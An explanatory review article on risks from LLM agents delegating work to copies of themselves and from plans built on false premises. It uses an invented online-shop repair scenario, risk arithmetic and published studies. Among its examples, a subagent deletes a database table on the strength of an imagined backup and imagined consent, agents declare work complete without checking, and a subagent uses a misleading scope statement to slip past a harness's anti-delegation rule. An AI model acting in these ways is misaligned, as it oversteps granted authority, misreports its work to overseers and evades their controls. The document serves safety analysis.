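# Self-Delegation and Hallucinated Plans in Language Model Agents: Emergent Risks and Threat Models

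## What self-delegation and hallucinated plans are

A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the result. Self-delegation occurs when an agent decides on its own to pass part of its task to another running copy of a model, often the same model. A hallucinated plan is a plan with at least one step that depends on a tool, object, permission, state or past result that does not exist. The two can occur in the same run. Self-delegation is usually a feature that the agent's makers intended, but tests of one model at a time may miss its risks because it always involves more than one running copy. A hallucinated plan is an error that usually starts in one model. Such tests may miss its risks too, because it affects the whole system only when later steps or other copies rely on it.

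### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, reserves the word "agent" for systems with the full loop of planning, acting and observing. Software called the harness runs this loop. For example, if the model writes a request to list the files in a folder, the harness parses the request as a tool call, runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads next. The model can access the computer only through the harness.

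In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for programming work. They count everything around the model as harness, including the permission checks and the code that starts further agents. The smallest of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model a single tool, the command line. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools.

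A model's context is the text available to it at a given moment. It holds the instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier output and the results of its tool calls, and it has a maximum size. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared thirteen open-source coding agents and found that Mini-SWE-Agent crashes when the context overflows, while OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI have a model summarise the older history. Gemini CLI then runs one more turn to check whether the summary lost anything important. Hours into a task, an agent may therefore be working from a summary of what it did, which can omit details such as the fact that a backup folder was empty.

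An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. Two instances of the same model have the same abilities and tendencies, but one may have an error message in its context that the other lacks.

In an invented example, an online shop's order service fails at night after a faulty database change, and an engineer asks an agent to repair it. The agent starts three subagents, which are instances that each do part of its task. One reads the logs, one reviews the latest code change, and one works out how to repair the database. The third subagent plans to delete the damaged orders table and restore it from last night's backup, but that backup doesn't exist because the nightly backup job stopped working two weeks ago and nobody noticed.

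### How agents delegate to themselves

Self-delegation includes what Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, call dynamic concurrency, in which a main agent decides during the run whether, when and how to start subagents. The term is slightly wider than dynamic concurrency because it also covers an agent that starts one subagent and waits for it to finish. It excludes what they call static concurrency, in which a programmer fixes the roles in advance. MetaGPT, for example, assigns the roles of product manager, architect and engineer to different agents. It also excludes the case where the engineer hands the repair to the agent, because there a person delegates to a machine.

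A model starts a subagent by making a tool call. Rombaut found that Codex CLI gives the model separate tools to start a subagent, send it input, resume it, wait for it and close it. The model decides when to start one and what to assign it. In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the model calls a single task tool and picks from specialists (build, plan, explore and general) whose tools and permissions the harness sets. The explore specialist has reading tools and a command line but by default no editing tools. Barbaste and colleagues found that users can add specialists through configuration files, and that OpenCode can have a model generate the definition of a new one.

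Codex often leaves the decision whether to use subagents to a person. According to OpenAI's documentation, the version that runs on a user's own machine starts subagents when the user asks for them or when a project's standing instructions call for delegation. ChatGPT at its Ultra setting can also delegate unprompted where parallel work would help. Delegation can therefore be the agent's own decision to different degrees. A user may decide to use subagents while the model still decides how many to start, what instructions to give them, and what to do with their answers. In the shop example, the engineer said nothing about subagents, and the agent made all of those choices.

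How a model delegates depends a good deal on the wording of its instructions. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces instructions that recommend subagents for easy subtasks that can run alongside the main agent's work, and forbid handing off urgent work on which the next step depends. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares three runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one programming task. When merely allowed to delegate, the main agent used subagents to probe the program it had to reproduce and wrote the code itself. When asked for parallel work, it had subagents write whole modules. Three runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that testers who vary only the model will get an incomplete picture of when it delegates, because they should vary the instructions too.

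Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support subagents, and they differ in how much information passes between the parent agent and the subagent. A Codex subagent can start with the parent's full conversation, the last few turns or nothing. In Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent starts fresh, while a "fork" inherits everything, and the model can start a fork on its own. A fresh subagent depends heavily on its brief, so the handbook advises users to state in every brief which sources and actions are allowed and when the subagent should stop and report uncertainty. The subagent returns less information than it receives. OpenCode, for example, gives the parent only the subagent's final text. In the shop, the main agent would read a short paragraph proposing a restore from backup, but would not see which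 folder listings, if any, the subagent had looked at.

Subagents can also start subagents. *Spine* (2026) describes this recursive pattern, in which each child has its own context and can call more children before returning a result. Harnesses usually cap the depth of the tree, which can grow quickly with each level. OpenAI's *Subagents*, an earlier version of the Codex documentation, gives a default of one level and warns that a higher limit can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of new subagents. The Claude Code handbook gives three levels.

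Delegation also raises the question of authority, meaning what an agent is permitted to do rather than what it is technically able to do. Attenuation is the rule that a subagent may receive less authority than the agent that started it, but never more. Hermes, an open-source harness, applies this rule to tools. It gives a child only tools that the parent also has, and removes several more, including the one for further delegation. Codex passes down the parent's current permission settings, and according to OpenAI, a permissive choice the user made during the session carries over even if the subagent's own file sets a different default. This respects attenuation but does not give the child less authority than the parent. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives a practical reason to narrow a subagent's tools. Early versions of its system gave subagents the same tools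 as the main agent, and the two conflicted when both tried to update the same to-do list.

Developers accept these complications because subagents can work on independent tasks at the same time and keep clutter out of the main agent's context. For example, a subagent can read ten thousand lines of logs and return five lines to the main agent. OpenAI's documentation describes two problems that such clutter causes. In "context pollution", test logs and command output bury the information that matters. In "context rot", performance gradually declines as a conversation fills with less relevant detail.

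It is less clear how often delegation helps. Li and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 354 programming tasks, once with subagents available and once without. On the benchmark with the longest tasks, Claude Code solved six of 28 with subagents and two without. On short bug fixes, its success rate fell from 83% without subagents to 59% with them. Across the three agents, subagents multiplied the use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, by 1.41 to 3.31, and the average run took longer in 14 of 15 comparisons. The agents started more subagents as tasks got harder, averaging about seven for easy tasks and sixteen for hard ones. On the hardest group, Claude Code averaged 134 per task. Any risks from self-delegation are therefore likely to be concentrated in long, difficult tasks, where a person is least able to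 follow every instance.

### Hallucinated plans and their false premises

Any of a plan's premises can be false. The table continues the shop example and sorts false premises by what is missing, because the consequences differ.

| Kind of premise | What the repair plan assumes | What happens when the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A one-step restore command, which the harness does not offer | The harness returns an error |
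| Object | Last night's backup | The restore fails, perhaps after the deletion |
| Permission | The engineer's consent to delete tables | The deletion may well succeed |
| State | The service has stopped taking orders | New orders arrive and vanish with the table |
| Past result | A successful trial restore, which no instance ran | Nothing goes wrong until the real restore |

Researchers have documented several of these kinds. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a collection of test situations for agents, includes agents that click a nonexistent button, assume a state that does not exist, or repeat steps that their own record shows are finished. *HEAL* (2025) studies models that plan for robots. Asked to arrange chairs, one model set the goal that a chair be in the state "arranged", although the robot's software allowed only clean, free, grabbed and occupied. Under *HEAL*'s standard, a model should decline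 to produce a plan when a key object is missing.

A plan can rely on a tool that never existed or one that has since been removed. Rombaut found that Codex CLI rebuilds its list of tools before every call to the model. A plan can therefore name a tool that was available two steps earlier but no longer is.

A plan's premises about permission deserve particular suspicion. A missing tool or file usually causes an error, but a missing permission does so only if the harness enforces it. When Codex runs with nobody present to approve an action, the action fails and the parent receives the error. Pi, another harness in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, lets its built-in tools run with all the permissions of the user who started it. In Pi, a plan based on imagined consent therefore runs to the end without any sign of the problem in the tool results.

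Only the truth of the premise matters under this definition, not its source. *MIRAGE-Bench* instead defines an agent's hallucination as an action unfaithful to what the agent has in front of it, such as its own history. The two definitions can give different results once instances exchange messages. Suppose the third subagent reports that last night's backup is available, and the main agent bases the rest of the repair on that report. The main agent is faithful to its context and would pass a test for faithfulness, but its plan still depends on a backup that does not exist. For questions about whole systems, truth of the premises is the more useful criterion, because the orders table is lost whether or not the main agent was faithful to its context.

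Some authors use "hallucination" more broadly. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, applies the term to plausible plans that are "logically flawed or unsupported", including plans that only leave out a necessary step. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) makes narrower distinctions. Its six types of planning error separate invented facts and results from misread goals, early stopping and misuse of tools, though one plan can contain several types. The narrower usage is better here because checking whether a file exists will catch an invented backup but not bad judgement. A rough test is whether the plan would work if its premise were true. The shop's plan would work if the backup existed, so the fault lies in the premise. A plan to restore a real backup from last year would be a poor plan but not a hallucinated one, because that backup exists.

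Some real cases are hard to classify as either hallucinated plans or merely poor ones. In one of the runs that Li and colleagues analysed, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent started 20 subagents and waited for all of them, assuming they could take up to two hours. Time ran out before the main agent assembled or tested the parts, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. If the plan relied on those two hours, it rested on a false premise about the state of the run. If the agent had the deadline in its context and scheduled badly anyway, the plan was just poor. Either way, self-delegation made the consequences of the mistake serious.

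A false report about finished work is different from a hallucinated plan. For example, "The orders table is back and customers can buy again" can be false even if the plan behind the work was sound. The closest failure that Li and colleagues catalogued is a main agent declaring the whole task complete without checking, which accounts for 18 of 804 instances. Such a declaration may happen to be true, but if it is false and another instance of the model plans around it, the new plan rests on a false premise about a past result.

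### Single-model failures, emergent risks and threat models

A single-model failure is one that an instance can produce, and a tester can measure, when the instance works alone. Inventing the backup is an example. A tester can give a lone instance the same logs, ask for a repair plan, and count how often it relies on a backup without checking for one. An emergent risk arises from how instances, tools and shared records interact, so tests of one instance do not reveal it. Self-delegation provides clear candidates for emergent risks. Of the 804 failures in the catalogue by Li and colleagues, 213 involved instances that wrote to the same files or workspace at the same time and interfered with each other, often by overwriting finished work. Such collisions require more than one instance and can happen without any hallucination.

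A cascade, in which one error spreads through later steps or other instances that accept it as true, is harder to classify. Reid and colleagues argue that interacting agents produce failures that are absent with a single agent, and that they also spread and amplify each other's individual errors. They grant that many of the failures they examine are amplified individual errors. Whether a cascade counts as emergent depends on what a single-instance test would have predicted. If the shop's loss follows directly from how often one instance invents backups, the single-instance test was adequate and the system inherited the problem from that instance. But if the subagent reviewing the code reads about the backup, treats any mistake as reversible, and releases a risky fix it would otherwise have held back, the extra damage depends on which subagents relied on the false claim and how they used it.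 Testing the third subagent alone can't measure that.

A threat model is a structured description of what could go wrong in a system, how it could happen, how bad it would be, and what would prevent it. In computer security it often starts from an attacker, but things can go wrong at the shop without one. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, argue that an agent's memory and tools create risks that threat models for text-only language models don't cover. Reid and colleagues provide terms for tracing such risks. A risk factor is a condition that makes failure more likely, such as the shop's subagent being able to delete tables and returning only a summary. The failure mode is the specific way things go wrong, in this case a deletion before anyone has confirmed that a restore is possible. A prevention control would have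 the harness refuse the deletion until it has found and read the backup, and a recovery control would keep a copy of the damaged table so that the engineer can undo the loss.

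## Theory: when many agents are riskier than one

### What would make a risk distinct

Many authors hold that groups of agents are dangerous in their own right. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), for example, lists collusion, cascading failures and information leaks as dynamics that "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". Assessing such claims requires a criterion that rules out some risks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) offers a partial one by excluding any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system.

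A risk is distinct if the harm needs more than one instance, as when two subagents overwrite each other's files. It is also distinct if the harm grows with the number of instances, or with the connections between them, in a way that single-instance tests do not show. Any fallible system fails more often when it runs more often, but a tester can work out the total from the failure rate and the number of runs. Growth makes a risk distinct only if that calculation gives the wrong answer or needs a quantity that single-instance tests do not measure.

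### Compounding errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that if an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time. Its chance of success falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so a difference that looks trivial in a single-step test can determine whether a long task succeeds.

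The same arithmetic applies to a tree of instances. If an agent starts four subagents, and each instance starts four more until the tree is three levels deep below the root, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 instances. If each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.999^85, or about 8%. One instance doing 85 separate jobs, with the same independent chance of harm on each, would also have an 8% chance, so this risk is not specific to delegation.

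Neither calculation accounts for error correction. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system gave each move to its own small agent and sampled answers until one led every other by k votes. If the right answer comes up with probability p and competes with one wrong answer, it wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). When p is 99% and k is 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, so the whole task succeeds about 99% of the time. Without voting, the chance of success would be practically zero. Using more instances made this system far safer, but the puzzle suits the method unusually well because the steps are tiny and the researchers defined them in advance.

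The formula p^t also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task in which a model looks up numbers and keeps a running total. When they planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the model made more errors later. This happened even with larger models, but largely not with models that reason at length before answering. For other models, one mistake raises the chance of the next, so p^t is too optimistic.

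Data from longer tasks are harder to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of task length, measured by how long a person would need. He withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that the chance of failure falls as a task proceeds. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length cannot show whether the chance falls within each task. If half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per minute and half carry 1%, the average starts at 5.5%. After thirty minutes, most of the harder tasks have failed, and the average among the remaining tasks is about 1.5%, even though the chance for each task has stayed the same.

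Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models and compared their accuracy on the same opening steps in shorter and longer versions of a task. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time, and longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. Tests on short jobs will therefore underestimate the error rate on long ones. But an agent may lower the error rate on part of its work by giving that part to a subagent as a short job with a short prompt.

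*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". One of its examples is Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered, so an average error rate doesn't describe either the profitable runs or the failed ones well.

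### How authority spreads through a tree

In the 85-instance tree, every instance has the same chance of doing harm. In practice, many subagents only read files or draft text, and serious harm usually requires authority to delete, deploy or send something. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) analyses trees in which only some subagents receive such authority.

1. Each instance with authority starts m candidates, meaning subagents that might receive authority too. Each candidate receives it with probability s. An authorised instance therefore produces R = ms authorised children on average. R is the reproduction number, a term epidemiologists use for the number of new infections that each case causes.
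2. Each authorised instance causes a catastrophe with probability p, independently of the others. A candidate without authority causes none, and nothing below it receives authority.
3. Let h be the probability that the whole tree does no harm. A candidate's branch is harmless if the candidate gets no authority, which has probability 1 − s. It is also harmless if the candidate gets authority and nothing in its branch does harm. That has probability sh, because the branch follows the same rules as the whole tree.
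4. The tree is harmless only if the root and all m branches are harmless, so h = (1 − p)(1 − s + sh)^m.

Wang lets the number of candidates vary at random, while this equation fixes it at m. The equation can be solved by starting with h = 1 on the right-hand side and repeatedly substituting the result back in. Each pass adds one level to the tree, and the values converge to the answer for a tree of unlimited depth. The table gives the total risk, 1 − h, for four candidates and a local risk of 1 in 1,000.

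| Chance that a candidate gets authority (s) | Reproduction number (R) | Total risk, unlimited depth | Total risk, three levels below the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.50% | 0.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 5.06% | 0.40% |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | 40.5% | 0.53% |
| 1.00 | 4.0 | 100% | 8.2% |

When R is below one, lines of authority eventually end. The expected number of authorised instances, including the root, is 1/(1 − R). The total risk is roughly that number times the local risk p, so halving p roughly halves the total. With R = 0.8 and p = 0.1%, there are an average of five instances and the total risk is about 0.5%.

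When R equals one, the total risk is proportional to the square root of the local risk, p. With four candidates, the total is roughly √(2p/0.75), or 5.2%, close to the exact 5.06%. Developers would therefore have to cut the local risk to a quarter of its value to halve the total.

When R is above one, some trees never stop growing. If each instance carries any risk of harm, a tree that grows forever is certain to do harm eventually. The total risk therefore cannot fall below the chance of endless growth, which is 40.2% when s = 0.30. Making every instance a hundred times safer would lower the total only from 40.5% to 40.2%.

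That floor disappears when the delegation tree has finite depth, as Wang notes, and actual harnesses impose limits. With s = 0.30, the risk is about 0.53% with a cap of three levels, the default in Claude Code, and about 3% with ten. Wang offers the branching calculation as a diagnostic, not a literal description of deployed agents. The jump at R = 1 is a warning against unlimited delegation of authority rather than a forecast of how current coding agents will behave.

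The calculation identifies a quantity that single-instance tests miss. Testing one instance can reveal p, but s depends on the harness, permission settings and instructions, and m depends on how readily the agent delegates. So two companies could run the same model with the same p and have very different total risks. This meets the second condition for a distinct risk, though the effect is modest in shallow trees.

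### Shared defects

Wang also assumes that instances fail independently, which is doubtful when they are all copies of one model. A shared defect, such as a habit of treating any folder named "backup" as a working backup, can affect every copy at once. Suppose that with probability γ such a defect is present and causes a catastrophe for certain, and that otherwise the branching calculation holds with total risk x. The overall risk is then γ + (1 − γ)x. With γ at 1% and the s = 0.20 tree, it is about 1.5%. Reducing the independent failures to zero would still leave 1%. (Wang's proposed safeguard, a risk budget shared by the whole tree, comes with a guarantee that does not need independence.)

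For a given error rate, shared errors make it less likely that any instance fails, but also less likely that another instance catches the failure. If the 85 instances each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing harm and fail independently, there is an 8% chance that at least one does harm. If they always fail together, the chance is only 0.1%, because all the failures occur in the same few runs. But in those runs, no instance is left to catch the mistake. Suppose a worker and a reviewer each go wrong once in 1,000 cases, and harm follows only if both do. Harm then occurs once in a million cases if their errors are independent, but once in 1,000 if their errors are fully shared, the same rate as with no reviewer.

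Voting has the same weakness. Meyerson and colleagues' method requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. If copies of a model give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of four only about one time in six, which is worse than asking a single copy. Meyerson and colleagues discarded badly formatted answers partly because they expected such answers to signal errors that several samples would share. That filter would not catch a well-formatted answer based on a shared false belief. How often different models' errors coincide has to be measured.

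Shared defects matter more for hallucinated plans than the branching calculation. In the shop example, the agent might ask three fresh copies whether the plan to delete and restore the orders table is safe. If all three assume there is a nightly backup because most shops have one, their agreement raises confidence in the plan without providing any evidence that this shop has a backup.

### When a false claim passes between instances

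A hallucinated premise can also spread through messages. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this as contagion. In this model, an instance adopts a false claim when its output states the claim or its conclusion would fail without it. The second case covers a subagent that never mentions the backup but approves a step that is safe only if the backup exists.

The calculation uses three quantities. β is the chance per round that a false claim in one instance's output leads a reader to rely on it. δ is the chance per round that an instance drops the claim because it checks the facts, corrects itself or loses the claim from its context. ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly messages can circulate among the instances. While few instances hold the claim, its expected spread changes by a factor of about (1 − δ) + βρ per round, so it grows if βρ is greater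 than δ.

The number of connections can determine whether a false claim tends to fade or grow. When a main agent exchanges messages with n subagents that do not write to each other, ρ is the square root of n. Let β be 0.2 and δ be 0.3. With one subagent, βρ is 0.2 and a false claim tends to fade. With two, βρ is about 0.28, still below the threshold of 0.3. With three, it is about 0.35 and the claim tends to grow, even though β and δ, which describe the individual instances, have not changed.

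The threshold applies to claims that circulate. In a one-way chain, where each instance reads only the one before it, ρ is zero and no claim can sustain itself. But a false claim can still pass down the chain once and reach the instance that deletes the table, so a single error in the wrong place can cause harm even in a system below the threshold.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) models an agent as more likely to adopt a claim that its source states confidently, and less likely to adopt one that conflicts with its own view. It measures spread with a reproduction number for false claims, which sustain themselves if the number is above one and fade if it is below. In tests with six agents answering general-knowledge questions over five rounds, the estimated number was 1.08 without any defence, and 1.21 when a few agents held most of the connections. Both values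 are close enough to one that the arrangement of the network could determine whether false claims persist or fade.

Errors are hard to correct in trivia questions because the agents mostly have one another's answers to go on. Agents carrying out a plan eventually get evidence from their environment. For example, an instance that lists the backup folder will see that it is empty, which raises δ. But an imagined permission often produces no error, so nothing comparable slows its spread.

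### Harm without a faulty instance

In the calculations so far, at least one instance makes a mistake. Other theoretical results show how a system can fail even when every part passes its own test.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone. The proof needs only three elements: a capability u₁ held by one agent, a capability u₂ held by the other, and a forbidden result f that requires both. In the shop, one subagent might be able to read customer records while another can post to a public bug tracker. If the first sends what it reads to the second, private data can become public. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool runs contained steps that needed several capabilities at once. That figure counts joint requirements of any kind, most of which would be harmless.

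The theorem depends on agents holding different capabilities, so it applies to copies of one model only where their tools or authority differ. Attenuation limits the danger further. Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe. If subagents receive only authority that their parent already holds, their combined authority is a subset of the parent's, so they cannot create a forbidden combination that the parent lacked. In the shop, the main agent must already have been able to read the records and post publicly, so a careful test of that agent could have found the danger, even though tests of the two subagents would have missed it. The theorem matters more when agents with separately granted authority begin to cooperate.

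Handovers can also cause failure by leaving facts out. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) studies a coordinator that plans from specialists' short reports, all assumed to be accurate. It divides the coordinator's risk of a wrong plan into the risk that would remain even if the coordinator used its information perfectly and the extra risk from using that information badly. Reviewing the same reports again can reduce only the extra risk. To reduce the remaining risk, the coordinator must go back to the original records.

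One of their results shows that the choice of report can greatly change how many checks a coordinator needs. Suppose an appointment requires two providers to be free in the same slot. There are a hundred slots, numbered 00 to 99, and each provider is free in only one. Each specialist can report one digit of its provider's slot number. If both report the first digit and the digits match, ten candidate slots remain, and the coordinator may need ten checks to be certain whether the providers share a slot. If one reports the first digit and the other reports the second, only one candidate remains, and two checks are enough. The reports are equally long and accurate in both designs, so testing each specialist alone would give both designs the same score.

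Self-delegation can lead to a hallucinated plan when a handover between instances creates a false premise that none of them invented. A subagent may truthfully report that "nightly backups are configured" but leave out that the backup folder is empty. If the main agent then plans a restore, the plan depends on a backup that does not exist. Asking another copy to review the same sentence will not reveal that the folder is empty.

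### Endless delegation

Self-delegation can also fail without causing any outside damage. An agent passes its whole task to a copy, the copy does the same, and the chain continues while no agent does the work. Each handover can look reasonable to a tester who examines it alone, because the job is large, the instructions recommend subagents for large jobs, and the brief is complete.

A copy that receives nearly the same prompt as its parent is likely to make the same choice, so one handover of the whole task is evidence that another will follow. This makes long chains of handovers more likely than they would be if each instance chose independently. With independent choices and a 50% chance of passing on the whole task, ten handovers in a row would happen about once in 1,000 runs.

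In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe a rule against endless delegation in Volt, a coding agent they adapted from OpenCode. When a subagent wants to start another subagent, it must state which part of the work it will hand off and which part it will keep. If it cannot name anything it will keep, the harness rejects the request with an instruction to do the work itself. Each level must therefore pass on less work than it received.

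Suppose a job has ten indivisible pieces. The first subagent bound by the rule keeps at least one and passes on at most nine, the next passes on at most eight, and after ten levels nothing remains to delegate. Such a process is called well-founded, meaning that it cannot descend forever. This holds only because the work has a smallest piece. If each level could always keep half and pass on the other half, the amount would keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

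The scope rule also needs honest descriptions. A subagent tells the harness what work it will keep, and it could write "review the final result" while handing over everything else. The guarantee holds for the real work only if the statement matches it. A plain depth limit ends the chain without such a statement, because the last instance cannot delegate and must do the job or fail. However, the scope rule also allows deep trees, provided each level contributes something.

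The rule does not apply to the root agent, which has no parent, to read-only subagents, which cannot start others, or to agents that split work into parallel parts. For parallel work, Volt has a separate tool that starts a subagent for every item in a list, and those subagents can use the same tool again. Ehrlich and Blackman report that this nesting has not grown out of control in their use, probably because each level handles smaller items, but they do not claim that the scope rule prevents runaway nesting.

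Their evaluation found no excessive delegation, and they take this as confirmation that the rule is sufficient in practice. This is weak evidence because the evaluation compared Volt only with Claude Code and the bare model, so it cannot show how often runaway chains would occur in Volt without the rule. The evaluation used OOLONG, a benchmark that tests whether a system can gather and count information across long texts. Much of Volt's advantage came from a tool that sends list items to a model in parallel, and endless handovers are unlikely in that kind of work.

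The rule also doesn't prevent other problems. A subagent can keep one piece of a hundred, pass on ninety-nine, and still obey the rule. Wang notes that a growing tree of agents can consume unlimited computing power even when none of them can do outside harm.

### The case that this is ordinary reliability arithmetic

A sceptic can accept all these results and still argue that they show nothing new, since the failures arise in single models and a system only gives them more chances to occur. The calculation for the 85-instance tree uses only one error rate and one count of instances. When R is below 1, Wang's total risk is approximately the local error rate multiplied by the expected number of authorised instances. False claims spread because individual instances treat what they read as true, and a tester can measure this by giving one instance a false message. Spera acknowledges that security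 researchers have studied the dangers of combined privileges for decades.

Much of this is correct. When failures are independent, authority is limited and the number of instances is known, multiplying the risk from one instance by the number of instances is enough, and calling the result emergent would add nothing. By giving one instance the right prompt, a tester could even estimate how likely it is to delegate a whole task.

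The right prompt is hard to know because a subagent's inputs come from other instances in the system. In Wang's example, half of all possible branches carry no risk and half carry a risk of 2r, so a monitor that reports r is correct on average. If the parent gives authority mainly to the difficult branches, which are the risky ones, the risk among those it selects rises toward 2r, twice what the monitor reports, even though no single instance has changed. Agents often delegate a job because it is difficult, so this kind of selection is plausible, and it can recur at every level of delegation.

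The sceptic can reply that testers should use the inputs that subagents actually receive. That would fix the estimate, but collecting those inputs requires running the whole system and recording the run. The disagreement is then mostly about what counts as a single-instance test. Few risks are distinct if the term covers any measurement of one instance under conditions copied from a full run, but several are if it means the usual practice of giving one model a fixed set of tasks.

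The result by Ao and colleagues is harder for the sceptic to explain, because the specialists in their model make no errors that could multiply. Their reports are true, but even if the coordinator reasons perfectly, it cannot arrive at some plans without going back to the records. Similarly, subagents that write to the same file can interfere with one another even when each edit is correct, because the loss comes from the order of the edits.

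### What follows for each behaviour

Theory supports the view that self-delegation carries a distinct risk. Endless handovers and conflicting edits require more than one instance, the spread of authority depends on properties of the whole system, and selection can make an estimate that is accurate for a single instance wrong for the system. The size of the risk depends on the design. If a tree is only one or two levels deep and few subagents can do anything irreversible, ordinary arithmetic on single-instance estimates will usually approximate the risk well. The argument for a distinct risk is strongest for deep trees in which subagents inherit their parent's authority, and for copies that review one another's work.

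The case that many agents are riskier than one is weaker and more conditional for hallucinated plans, because testing one instance can usually measure how often it invents a premise. An invented premise becomes a distinct risk when other instances rely on it, and when the copies meant to catch it share the belief behind it. Single-instance tests miss false premises that arise from an accurate but incomplete report, because no single instance has hallucinated. Theory can explain what would make a false premise spread, but not how often agents adopt one or how quickly a tool result corrects it.

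## Experiments on plans with false premises

Because a hallucinated plan usually starts in a single model, researchers can measure how often such plans occur without running a multi-agent system. Their figures range from under 1% to about two thirds, largely because the studies count different things. The best models tested invent a fact or a result in only a few percent of ordinary plans, but they often continue when something the task needs is missing.

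### Checking a plan step by step

Classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, has an exact test for whether a plan works. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state meets the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) applied this test to language models. One of its five sets of tasks is Blocksworld, a standard puzzle with four actions in which a robot arm moves blocks one at a time.

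| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear (nothing is on it), X is on the table, the arm is empty | The arm holds X |
| Put down X | The arm holds X | X is on the table and clear, the arm is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, the arm is empty | The arm holds X, Y is clear |
| Stack X on Y | The arm holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y and clear, Y is no longer clear, the arm is empty |

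Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands next to them on the table, and the arm is empty. The goal is to have A on B. A model proposes three steps: unstack C from A, pick up A, and stack A on B. A validator, which is a program that works through a plan while keeping track of the state, would check it like this:

1. Unstack C from A. C is on A, C is clear and the arm is empty, so the step can go ahead. The arm now holds C, and A is clear.
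2. Pick up A. A is clear and on the table, but the arm isn't empty. The validator rejects the plan and reports this step and the precondition that failed.

Putting C down before picking up A makes the plan valid. The original plan required an empty arm, but the arm was holding C, just as the shop's repair plan required a backup that did not exist.

A validator finds the broken precondition but not the reason for it. The model may have tracked the arm's contents incorrectly, or it may have failed to apply the rule that the arm must be empty. A validator also needs an accurate description of the world, which takes a few lines for Blocksworld. For the online shop, someone would have to specify that a restore needs a backup, and the validator would need a way to check whether one exists.

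### Rival definitions of a hallucinated action

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses preconditions to define hallucination in coding agents. Let φ(a) be the set of preconditions of an action a, and let s be the state of the files and software just before the action. The hallucination set H(a, s) contains every condition in φ(a) that is false in s, and the action is hallucinated if this set is not empty. For the faulty step in Blocksworld, φ(a) is {A is clear, A is on the table, the arm is empty} and H(a, s) is {the arm is empty}.

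Other researchers use narrower or wider definitions. When screening its test cases for errors, the *Agent Planning Benchmark* counted only calls to non-existent tools and references to non-existent data as hallucination, and treated a missing prerequisite as a logic error. *AgentHallu* (2026) includes subgoals that do not fit the task. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) uses the term "planning hallucination" for cases where an agent makes up unsupported premises while planning, which is close to the idea of a false premise.

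The widest definition comes from Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, who study plans for recovering from cyberattacks. They count an action as hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time left to finish the task. If T_t is the time left at stage t, assuming the best possible choices from then on, action a_t is hallucinated when

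E[T_{t+1} | a_0, …, a_t] ≥ E[T_t | a_0, …, a_{t−1}].

One of their examples is an attempt to fix a vulnerability that does not exist, which also rests on a false premise. Another is shutting down a real part of the system that is unrelated to the attack. This may come only from bad judgement, not from a false premise.

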